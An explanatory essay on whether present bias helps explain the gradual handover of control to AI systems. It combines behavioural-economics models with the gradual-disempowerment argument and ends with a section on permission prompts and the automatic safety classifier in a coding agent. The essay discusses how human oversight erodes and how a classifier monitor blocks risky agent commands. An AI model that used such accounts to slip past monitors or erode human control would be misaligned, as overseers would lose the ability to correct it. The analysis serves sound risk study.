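# Present bias and the incremental handover of control to AI systems

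## Present bias and the gradual loss of human control

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to drop earlier plans when the time comes to act on them. For example, someone sincerely decides on Thursday to start a diet on Monday, then puts it off when Monday comes. Economists have studied present bias since the 1950s, mostly in saving, addiction and unpleasant work. Gradual disempowerment is a much newer hypothesis from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Under this hypothesis, humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to AI systems, without a sudden takeover. A handover step is a single decision to give an AI system a task or decision that a human used to handle.

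Handing a decision to an AI system usually saves effort or money now, while any drawback, such as losing a skill or a say in the decision, comes later. Present bias can lead to bad decisions when benefits and drawbacks are timed this way. But many sensible decisions also have immediate benefits and later drawbacks, as do many bad decisions with other causes. Determining whether present bias helps explain why individuals, companies and legislatures hand decisions to AI systems one small step at a time therefore requires a definition strict enough to rule some cases out.

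### Discounting and preference reversal

Most people would rather have a good thing sooner than later. Economists usually represent this with exponential discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of something one period away by a discount factor δ, which is at most 1, something two periods away by δ², and so on. A person with a low δ is very impatient but still consistent, because each period counts for δ times the one before it, whether the two periods are next week or ten years away. The passing of time alone therefore never changes how the person ranks two outcomes that arrive at different times.

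In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist R. H. Strotz (1956) asked when a person who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, if everything turns out as expected. He showed that when the weight of a future date depends on its distance from the present, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that the person will. If the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as it will be in 1957, a division of spending between them that looks right in 1956 will still look right in 1957. A date can also matter for reasons unrelated to its distance. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason gets no stronger as the day approaches.

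Present bias is one particular departure from steady discounting. The usual form, which Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, calls quasi-hyperbolic, keeps δ and adds a single number: the present-bias factor β, at most 1, by which a person multiplies everything that is not immediate. The weights become 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, and at time t the person tries to maximise

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

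where u is the satisfaction or displeasure felt in each period. With β = 1 this is steady discounting again. With β below 1 there is one extra drop, between now and the next period, and none after that. Seen from today, next year has weight βδ and the year after it βδ², so the later year counts for δ times the earlier. Once next year arrives it has weight 1, the year after it has weight βδ, and the later year now counts for only βδ times the earlier. Laibson's illustration is a person who wants to begin an aggressive savings plan next year and who, when next year comes, wants to postpone the sacrifice by another year.

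The same arithmetic shows exactly when a person changes their mind. Suppose one option yields a benefit a on a certain day, and another yields a larger benefit b one period later. Well in advance, the person prefers to wait if δb is greater than a. On the day itself, the person takes the smaller benefit if a is greater than βδb. The person therefore changes their mind whenever a lies between βδb and δb, a range that widens as β falls.

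This is a preference reversal, which means choosing one option in advance and the other when the time arrives, without having learned anything relevant in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who coined the term "present-biased preferences", give an example in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Asked on 1 February, virtually everyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people are apt to put the job off to 15 April. Someone who changes their mind because they find out on 1 April that the job is pointless is not showing a preference reversal in this sense.

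Even a small bias can matter. In their later review, *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) imagine thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased towards the present. An economist who sees only the monthly total and treats it as one decision will estimate enormous impatience. This is the best reason to suspect present bias in a process of many small steps, since no single step has to look reckless.

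People also differ in whether they foresee their own future present bias. Naive people don't, so they expect to carry out the plans they make today, while sophisticated people do. A naive smoker repeatedly plans to quit after the weekend and fails, whereas a sophisticated smoker foresees the temptation and keeps no cigarettes in the house. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated.

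Foreseeing one's own present bias can help or hurt, depending on the activity. Present-biased people put off activities that are immediately unpleasant, such as writing a paper, and rush into activities that are immediately rewarding, such as seeing a film. In the 1999 model, sophistication reduces the delay but makes the rush worse, because a person who expects to give in later sees less point in holding out now. Most steps in handing control to AI systems bring an immediate reward, so a manager who is convinced that the company will eventually automate a decision may automate it today because of that belief.

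Strotz saw two options for people who know this about themselves. They can make only plans that they will actually carry out, or they can use a commitment device, an arrangement made now that restricts their later choices or attaches a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest he could have earned. He was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, and suggested that those who cannot foresee their future wants and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open. This is a strong reason for keeping options open with AI, which changes from month to month.

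None of this proves that the earlier plan is better. Strotz thought of a person over time as many individuals, with no obvious way to decide whose wishes should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the planner and judge choices as if β were 1, ignoring present bias. Strotz's practical advice is close to theirs. He would trust a person to weigh his 1960 self against his 1970 self, provided neither date was near.

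### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well, although nothing in their nature makes them do so. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people in order to run. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important safeguard, though it is hard to notice because it has always been present.

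In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a government runs a risk if it badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from. States that can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxes tend to become more independent of their citizens. Even ideas have needed people to hold them, and the most destructive ones have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them.

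Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. AI, on this argument, could take over nearly all of them. The rest follows in steps:

- As economies, states and cultures come to need less human labour and thought, people lose both their deliberate influence and the protection of being needed.
- Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
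- Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping law and opinion. Repairs can backfire too: if the state supports citizens who no longer earn, they depend on a government that no longer depends on them.
- In the end people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. They might stay rich in absolute terms while losing their relative influence, or they might struggle to obtain land, energy and food.

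No AI system has to rebel at any point, or even disobey.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would let control slip away chiefly because of competitive pressure, since a party that holds back loses out to rivals that do not. A company that keeps close human oversight of its investments and suppliers will be slower than one that does not, and a state that relies on human planners may fall behind its neighbours. Over time, those who hand over control displace those who resist. This argument is about selection and involves little psychology. A board with no present bias (β = 1) and perfect foresight could still automate, because it would otherwise lose the business. Present bias is therefore not part of the original argument, and anyone who adds it has to show that it explains something competition does not.

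A handover step is also far from disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost effective influence, with no realistic means of ever getting it back. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or withdraw the authority. We can therefore learn little from counting handovers without also assessing how hard each one is to undo.

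### Objections to the hypothesis

The most developed criticism is that the mechanism is underspecified. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, the public looks on without organising, and AI spreads more or less uniformly across the world. History gives little support for assuming such passivity. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have bargained for rules on AI. The European Union, China and the United States also already regulate AI quite differently.

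Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply. They expect that pressure in one system will weaken resistance in the others, and that states with AI-run police forces could prevent revolt. Jedlička thinks this reply is underdeveloped, and he is partly right, since they give open conflict little space. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His criticism suggests that a smooth loss of control is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is sympathetic to the concept but calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it. It also warns that people may not detect the loss of control until they have already ceded authority.

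Another objection is that even if humans lose relative power, this might not be so bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper (2025), notes that the aristocracy declined as a class during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse. He argues that people who own land, businesses or shares could trade with AI systems to mutual benefit, much as retired people live on their savings. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws the opposite lesson from the same history in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He says the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth.

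The example doesn't settle the matter, because the aristocrats kept their comforts within a legal order that other humans ran and had reasons to maintain. Whether AI systems, or the institutions that rely on them, would have such reasons is still in dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further than Barnett. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that share human aims could be a very good outcome, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It adds that people might deal with problems as they emerge. This is the weakest part of the objection, because the hypothesis is that people lose the means of correction during the handover. The rest of the objection stands, and it matters for present bias because if a handover is a good choice, whoever accepts it has made no error for the bias to explain.

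The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans were ever in control and expects rival AI systems to check one another. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length and replies that no one had claimed that a single human will was in control. Institutions that failed people badly enough used to break down because they depended on those people. Competition among AI systems does not restore that dependence. The reply seems right, though it assumes that AI systems will replace nearly all human work.

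Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, calls "policy myopia" the primary mechanism of this loss of human control. He argues that governments attend to visible crises, neglect invisible, structural risks, and come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay. This favouring of conspicuous problems differs from present bias, which favours what is immediate. A vivid danger ten years away may get attention that a dull problem due tomorrow does not. His account also involves no preference reversals, and he describes the institutions as responding rationally to their incentives. He supports his claim with a simulation in which human capacity to govern falls past recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, but these dates follow from the dynamics he assumed.

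### When a handover is evidence of present bias

A handover is evidence of present bias only if the party making it would have refused it in advance, regrets it without having learned anything new, or would pay to be prevented from making it. All three signs can be misleading.

The most direct sign of present bias is refusing in advance to hand over control and then handing it over. This is a preference reversal, provided that the option has stayed the same. Suppose a bank promises never to let an AI system approve loans, and three years later lets a far better system do so. The bank has broken its promise, but it faces a different choice from the one it ruled out. Choices about AI normally change in this way, which makes clean reversals hard to find.

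Regret is common and hard to interpret. People regret sensible bets that went badly. They also regret their commitments, at least for the moment; Strotz remarked that a commitment that was never regretted would have had no purpose. Regret points to present bias if the person knew of a step's later drawbacks when taking it and would undo it as soon as no immediate benefit was at stake.

Willingness to pay for a restriction on one's own choices is not conclusive evidence of present bias. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin described commitment devices as "smoking guns" that no time-consistent preferences could explain, but by 2015 they were warning colleagues against reading too much into them. A shopper who keeps buying small packets of snacks may be guarding against temptation, or may wrongly predict each time that one small packet will be enough. Savers who lock their money away may want the higher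 return that such assets pay. Unwillingness to pay for a restriction doesn't rule out present bias either, because people who are naive about their own bias see no need for one.

The "same party" can be a group. Strotz allowed that his decision-maker might be a firm. The economists Phelps and Pollak devised the β-δ formula for the relations between generations, and Laibson borrowed it to describe conflict within one person. Strotz pictured a family of brothers in which the eldest divides each year's income from an estate and then dies, leaving the next to decide. The family's policy keeps changing although no brother changes his mind. A legislature after an election, or a company under a new chief executive, can look present-biased in the same way.

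### Six rival explanations

The same sequence of small steps can come from a worthwhile tradeoff, plain impatience, mistaken beliefs, habit, competitive pressure, or decision-makers who do not suffer the later harm.

A party for whom the handover is a good trade would choose it however far in advance it decided, and would still approve of it afterwards. A party that is merely impatient, with a low δ, would do the same, because it cares little about the later loss even when deciding in advance. But O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) calculate that someone who discounts at a constant rate and cares just 1% more about today than tomorrow would value a year from now at under 3% of today. Nobody cares that little about next year, so a noticeable preference for today over tomorrow suggests present bias rather than impatience alone.

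People who hand over control to an AI system because of mistaken beliefs regret it when they discover that the system makes more errors, or that a lost skill is harder to recover, than they expected. Better information beforehand would have prevented the handover. This explanation can overlap with present bias, since a naive person has mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior.

Habit is harder to distinguish from present bias. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a person with skill θ who can do a task alone or use an AI system with skill θₐ. The person's skill grows with unaided practice and decays with reliance. Reliance grows whenever the person's own loss, (1 − θ)², exceeds the loss from using the AI system, (1 − θₐ)² + λ, where λ is added friction, such as a deliberately inconvenient step in the procedure. Depending on where they start, the person can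 end up with lasting skill or dependent on the AI system, and a larger λ lets more starting points lead to skill. The person in this model reacts to present performance and does not reverse any preference. Friction still helps prevent dependence, so its success in a real case would not show that present bias had caused the dependence.

Competitive pressure can produce every sign of present bias. A company under such pressure may decide in advance against a handover, make it anyway, regret it, and lobby for a law against it. The difference is that a present-biased party would accept a rule that binds it alone, because it wants to restrain its own later choices, whereas a party under competitive pressure wants the rule only if it also binds its rivals. Cases without rivals are therefore especially valuable as evidence, but they are rare among companies and states.

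Decision-makers who will not bear the later losses from a choice can favor the short term without any present bias. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings, or a legislator about to retire, may weigh the future consistently and still leave the losses to someone else. For companies this is often the likelier explanation, because discounting applies to when people feel satisfaction or displeasure, not to when money changes hands, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress. A firm that can borrow freely and faces no uncertainty should choose the stream of payments with the highest present value, however impatient its owners are. If it gives up a larger later profit for a smaller one this quarter, the first thing to check is who is rewarded this quarter and whether they will still be there when the loss arrives.

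## A worked model of handing over control in small steps

A manager's team decides insurance claims, and an AI system can take over the work one type of claim at a time. Each handover step saves her trouble worth 8 today but brings her a loss of 10 later, when nobody on the team can judge that type of claim any more. The units measure her own satisfaction, not money, and she will still be in the job to bear the loss herself. She applies no steady discount to the future (δ = 1), but her present-bias factor β is 0.7.

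On the day, the saving of 8 counts in full and the later loss of 10 counts for 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she accepts. If someone had asked her a month earlier, both amounts would have been in the future. The saving would have counted for 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the loss for 7, so she would have declined. This switch is a preference reversal. After accepting ten such steps, she has gained 80 and lost 100.

The same comparison works for any step with an immediate gain G and a later loss L. She accepts on the day if G is greater than βL, but in advance only if G is greater than L. As in the choice between a smaller benefit and a larger, later one, present bias changes her decision only within a band:

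βL < G < L

For the manager, that means steps with a gain between 7 and 10. She refuses a step that gains 6 no matter when she decides, and she would be right to take a step that gains 11, which she would do even without the bias. If β is 0.95, the range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10. A weak present bias therefore explains few handovers unless the gains from AI cluster just below the losses.

The condition also limits the damage. Because she accepts a step only if its gain exceeds βL, each step leaves her worse off by less than (1 − β)L, which is 3 when β is 0.7 and 0.5 when β is 0.95. These losses add up over repeated steps, but when β is 0.7 her total net loss stays below 30% of everything she loses later, however many steps she takes.

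### Why it matters that the steps come one at a time

If the manager could hand over all ten types of claim today, saving 80 now and losing 100 later, she would accept that too, because the later loss counts for only 70. Small steps make a difference when the savings arrive one after another. Suppose one type of claim moves to the AI system each month, and she has to approve or reject the whole schedule today. Only the first saving is immediate, so the ten savings count for 8 + 0.7 × 72 = 58.4, against losses that count for 70, and she rejects the schedule. She would reject even a two-step schedule, because the savings count for 13.6 and the losses for 14. But if she decides month by month, she hands over all ten types.

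So a present-biased person can complete, step by step, a programme they would have rejected as a whole. A manager who thinks the programme worthwhile would approve it either way. Asking for a decision on the whole schedule is a fairly good way to tell these two people apart, if the later steps are known well enough to describe.

A naive manager takes the first step and plans to refuse the other nine. A sophisticated manager knows that she will take all ten. The steps are independent, so knowing this gives her no reason to refuse today's, but it does give her a reason to want all ten banned. Today she values the first step at 8 − 7 = 1 and each later one at 5.6 − 7 = −1.4, so she would give up as much as 11.6 for the ban. The naive manager would oppose it, because she thinks it would only deprive her of the first step's gain of 1.

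When there is only one handover to time, foresight can make the rush much worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person with a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. With β at 0.5, a naive person uses the coupon on the third Saturday, while a sophisticated person uses it on the first, when the film is worst. The sophisticated person foresees that they would not wait past the third Saturday, so they would rather use the coupon on the second. Because they foresee that too, they use it on the first.

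### Why taking control back is postponed

Suppose the manager comes to regret the handover and wants her team to decide claims again. Retraining them would cost her 6 today, and the cost rises by 1 with every month she waits, as experienced people leave and the old guidelines go out of date. Having the team decide claims again would be worth 20 to her later, whichever month she retrains them.

She should act today. But she counts today's price in full and next month's as only 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so she waits. Next month she compares 7 with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and waits again. A naive manager keeps waiting, each time sincerely planning to act the following month, until the price reaches 20 and acting is no longer worthwhile. By then she has forgone a net benefit of 14, although no single delay added more than 1 to the price.

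A sophisticated manager predicts when she would act if she waited now. Paying 8 in two months feels like paying 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 today, so she would rather wait than pay 6 now. Paying 9 in three months feels like paying 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 today, so she would rather pay 6 now. She therefore tolerates a delay of at most two months and pays at most 8.

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan proved a general version of this in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016). They represent a task as a network of possible steps, each with a cost, and multiply the cost of the next step by b, which equals 1/β. A sophisticated person never pays more than b times the lowest possible cost, however complicated the task. For the manager, the limit is 6/0.7, or about 8.6. For a naive person, the excess can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the price of retraining rose by 40% a month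 instead of by 1, the naive manager would still wait every month, and after ten months the price would be about 174.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found that people who underestimate their own bias can do as badly as people who are unaware of it. Suppose the manager's β is 0.7 but she believes it will be 0.85 from next month on. She then expects her future self to accept one more month of delay, since 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 is less than 7, but not two, since 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 is more. So she expects to finish within two months, finds that acceptable today, and waits. She reasons the same way every month, so she never acts.

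A weak bias can also do more harm when the manager is deciding whether to undo a handover than when she is accepting steps. Suppose β is 0.95 and the burden of undoing the handover is 6 now. If it rises by 1 a month, she acts at once, because waiting feels like 0.95 × 7 = 6.65, which is more than 6. If it rises by only 0.1 a month, waiting feels like 0.95 × 6.1 = 5.8, so she puts it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that for unpleasant tasks, even an arbitrarily small bias can make a naive person lose as much as the task allows anyone to lose. A slight present bias that affects almost none of the handovers might therefore still explain why nobody undoes them, so long as each month of delay adds very little to the burden.

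### Akerlof's parcel and Milgram's shocks

The economist George Akerlof describes this kind of delay in his lecture *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991). Joseph Stiglitz had visited him in India and left behind a box of clothes for him to post to the United States. Akerlof estimates that posting it would have taken a full day's work (the passage is reproduced in Socioproctology's *Akerlof on Procrastination*, 2025). Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next day. He eventually sent it with the belongings of a friend who was moving home.

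In Akerlof's model, sending the box costs c, Stiglitz's use of the clothes is worth x a day, and on a final date T the box can travel free. Akerlof gives extra weight to the cost of sending it today, and he puts the job off whenever that extra weight is greater than x. He keeps planning to send it tomorrow until c/x days before T. After that, the remaining days of use are worth less than the work, and he decides to wait for the free trip. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard these preferences as essentially the same as those in their own model, although Akerlof uses the term "salience", meaning that today's costs are more vivid than they should be.

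Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, object to the idea of salience. They defend the usual economic assumption that people are rational maximisers who sometimes make mistakes because information is costly. Costly information could explain why Akerlof misjudged the Indian post, or why he waited for a traveller, but it does not easily explain why he made the same plan every morning for eight months and never kept it.

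The obedience half of the lecture describes a different mechanism. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter led people to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to someone else. Akerlof argues that people dislike disobeying and mainly notice how far an act departs from the previous one, so a leader who chooses the size of the steps well can get them to act against their own values. Akerlof thought that people are commonly isolated outside the laboratory as they were in Milgram's experiments, and he applied the idea to cults and to Stalin's rise within the Bolshevik party.

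Suppose a person's awkwardness from refusing an instruction is 2, and their discomfort from obeying is the square of the number of levels they move from the last thing they did. They refuse to go up ten levels at once, because the discomfort would be 100. Going up one level causes a discomfort of only 1, so they do it, and after ten such steps they have reached the level they would have refused to jump to. The calculation includes no future consequences, so β plays no part in it.

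Gradual handovers could work like this too. A manager who has given the AI system nine types of claim may compare the tenth with the ninth, rather than with the time when her team decided everything. Her situation only partly resembles Milgram's experiments, because usually nobody is ordering her to continue or choosing the size of the steps. Someone whose point of comparison keeps moving mainly needs reminding of where they started, whereas present bias calls for a restriction agreed in advance. Akerlof advised limiting the initial commitment and continuing to give people information that contradicts the course they are on.

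### Adding a rival

So far the manager has had no competitors. Now suppose a rival firm has adopted the AI system, and refusing a step costs her 3 in lost business. Even with β = 1, she accepts, because the step leaves her worse off by 10 − 8 = 2, while refusing would leave her worse off by 3.

A promise that binds only her would now increase her loss from 2 to 3. If a rule bound the rival as well, neither would have to take the step and neither would lose anything. Kleinberg and Oren (2014) note in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* that removing options can never help a person whose preferences are consistent over time. That holds for someone acting alone, and it holds here as long as her promise does not change what the rival does.

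Competition also removes the preference reversal. If the manager has a β of 0.7 and knows about the rival, then a month in advance she weighs 0.7 × 11 = 7.7 against 7 and accepts the step. She would change her mind only if the rival appeared after she had made her plan, which would be new information.

Present bias and competition can also work together. Take a less attractive step, which gains only 6 and still costs 10 later:

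| Gain from the step | β = 1, no rival | β = 0.7, no rival | β = 1, with rival | β = 0.7, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | refuses | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 6 | refuses | refuses | refuses | accepts |

When the gain is 6, neither present bias nor the rival alone is enough to make her hand over control, but together they are, because 6 + 3 is more than 7. In this case a promise that binds only her does help, since taking the step would leave her 4 worse off and refusing only 3. Present bias therefore still matters under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but for a different range of gains, now from 4 to 7. An observer of a real company would need to know roughly how large the gain and the rival's threat are before accepting either explanation.

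### How strong is present bias?

The β of 0.7 is at the strong end of experimental estimates, and estimates that strong come from choices about work rather than money. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared choices about when to do tedious tasks with choices about when to receive payments. Participants were very slightly inconsistent over time in their choices about money and considerably more so in their choices about work. Those who showed more present bias about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment.

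*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that measured both. People recruited online copied out strings of characters on three consecutive days. At several piece rates, they chose how much to do that day and on the days to come, and they predicted some of their own later choices. All the pay arrived on the third day, so the researchers could vary how soon the work was separately from how soon the payment was. Participants took on 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day.

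This gave a β between 0.70 and 0.79 for effort. The estimates for money ranged from 0.95 to 1.09 and were not statistically different from 1. These are averages, however, and about as many people were biased towards the future as towards the present. Participants partly foresaw their bias over work, behaving as if they expected a β between 0.80 and 0.88. They resemble the manager who expects a β of 0.85 and never gets round to retraining her team.

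Cerrone and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer that also supports this. It covers studies in which people divide a budget of money or work between an earlier and a later date. Studies that used money often found no statistically significant present bias on average, while those that used work tended to find a significant one. People may still be impatient about some things money buys, because they can receive money on one date and enjoy what it buys on another, but they can't store an hour of tedious work.

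The certainty of the immediate benefit may also matter. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. Someone who hands a task to an AI system is usually sure of saving effort now, while the later loss may never come. If Reddinger's finding applies to such handovers, estimates from experiments with uncertain consequences could understate the bias in them.

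These numbers apply most directly to an individual who uses an AI system to avoid tedious work, but they come from small tasks over a few days. Cerrone's participants earned about 35 pence a day from their chosen tasks, whereas the harm from a lost skill may come years later. Applying the estimate to those years means assuming that the β-δ formula still holds. When a company's board weighs saving money now against losing money later, the estimates for money are the better guide, and they leave a narrow or empty band of gains. The same company may still employ hundreds of people who each decide how much of their own tedious work to delegate. If the company rather than the employee bears the later loss, however, the employee has a reason to delegate even without present bias (β = 1).

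Organisations can also correct the present bias of their members. Akerlof thought that setting schedules and deadlines might be an important part of management, in addition to getting the pay right. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) develops the idea that employers, who benefit from a reputation for good jobs, fix the hours and pace of work partly to keep naive workers from procrastinating. Colleagues may also be good at spotting the problem, since people in an experiment by Fedyk, which Cerrone and colleagues discuss, foresaw other people's present bias better than their own. But deadlines from above don't help whoever is at the top, and a group can look present-biased even when none of its members is. An estimate of β from individuals therefore can't simply be used as the β of a firm or a government.

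### Losing a skill without any present bias

The rising price of taking control back was an assumption in the manager's case. One way it could come about is through the decay of unused skills that Huang and Vishnoi model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Without added friction, their two equations for a person's skill θ and the share p of tasks that they delegate to an AI system of skill θₐ are

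dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the equation for skill, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from tasks done alone, and Δpθ is what they forget by delegating tasks, where Δ sets how fast they forget. In the equation for delegation, the expression in square brackets is the person's average loss from poor work minus the AI system's, and κ sets how quickly habits adjust. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

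The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a saddle, an equilibrium that the system approaches from some directions and moves away from in others. It lies at skill θ = θₐ and delegation p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With the default values θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2, skill is 0.5 and delegation is 0.33. The curve of starting points that lead to the saddle separates those that end in skill from those that end in dependence. Two people with nearly the same skill can therefore end up at opposite extremes if one delegates slightly more at the start.

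The feedback between skill and habit causes the split. If a person always delegated exactly 30% of their tasks, their skill would settle at about 0.54 wherever it started. A person can instead lose the skill entirely because they delegate more as their own work falls behind, which makes it fall further behind.

Take someone who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of the work to an AI system. At first, their average loss is 0.33 with the system's help, instead of 0.36 without it. But at that level of skill, the dividing curve is at a delegation of about 24%, so this person is on the way to dependence. Eventually the AI system does all the work, at a loss of 0.25, whereas unaided practice would have reduced the loss to zero. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI system, the advantage of delegating ends in finite time, at the latest when practice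 alone would have made them as good as the system.

The model produces an immediate gain followed by a lasting loss, which resembles the manager's ten steps, but it contains no β. One could object that responding only to current performance is present bias at its most extreme, because it ignores the future altogether. But if someone explained the two outcomes, a person who had merely failed to see where the habit was leading would cut back, while a present-biased person would agree that they should and plan to start next month.

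Better AI systems make dependence more likely in this model. If θₐ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of only 0.11. Better systems also reduce the lasting loss from dependence, which equals the AI system's own loss and falls from 0.25 to 0.04. With a very good system, the quality of the work is no longer the main thing at stake. The dependent person has lost the ability to check the system's decisions or take them back, and the model does not include that loss.

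Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, not to predict how fast a particular person loses a skill. Its assumptions favor unaided practice, which always leads to perfection eventually, over delegation, which in the main version teaches the person nothing. When they let people learn from the AI system's output, dependent users in their main specification kept some skill, but the model still produced two separate outcomes.

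## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. Some commands can do damage, such as deleting files or exposing passwords, so many agents first show a permission prompt, which describes the next action and lets the developer allow or refuse it. Reading the prompt takes effort now, while the harm from allowing the wrong action comes later, if it comes at all. Present bias could therefore lead developers to skip the reading or leave it to software.

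In 2026 the AI company Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, from asking the user for permission to reviewing actions automatically. It also published data on how users had handled the permission prompts.

### From asking first to automatic review

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could avoid the prompts by permanently allowing certain commands, confining the agent to a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do little harm), or switching off nearly all checks with an option whose name includes "dangerously".

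Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

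Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default setting steers beginners towards approving each action. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start. If so, the rise from 20% to 40% overstates how much any one person changed.

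On 24 March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It was first available as an optional preview for customers on one business plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains the procedure. Reading files and editing them within the project need no review. The classifier examines riskier actions, including most shell commands, with a quick check that errs towards blocking. Only actions that fail this check get a second, slower check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

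Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Users who had chosen a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. By 28 September, a later version had extended the new default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans the following week.

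Anthropic, not the users, took this last handover step. A user who never opens the settings hasn't made a decision that present bias could explain, unless they meant to restore the prompts and kept putting it off. People often keep a default, as retirement savers do, so leaving the setting unchanged is weak evidence of what they prefer.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's main reason for the change was approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to prompts after approving many of them. In March it reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

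The same August post reports an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through coding sessions in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although approving it never ran anything harmful. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

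The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands during a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

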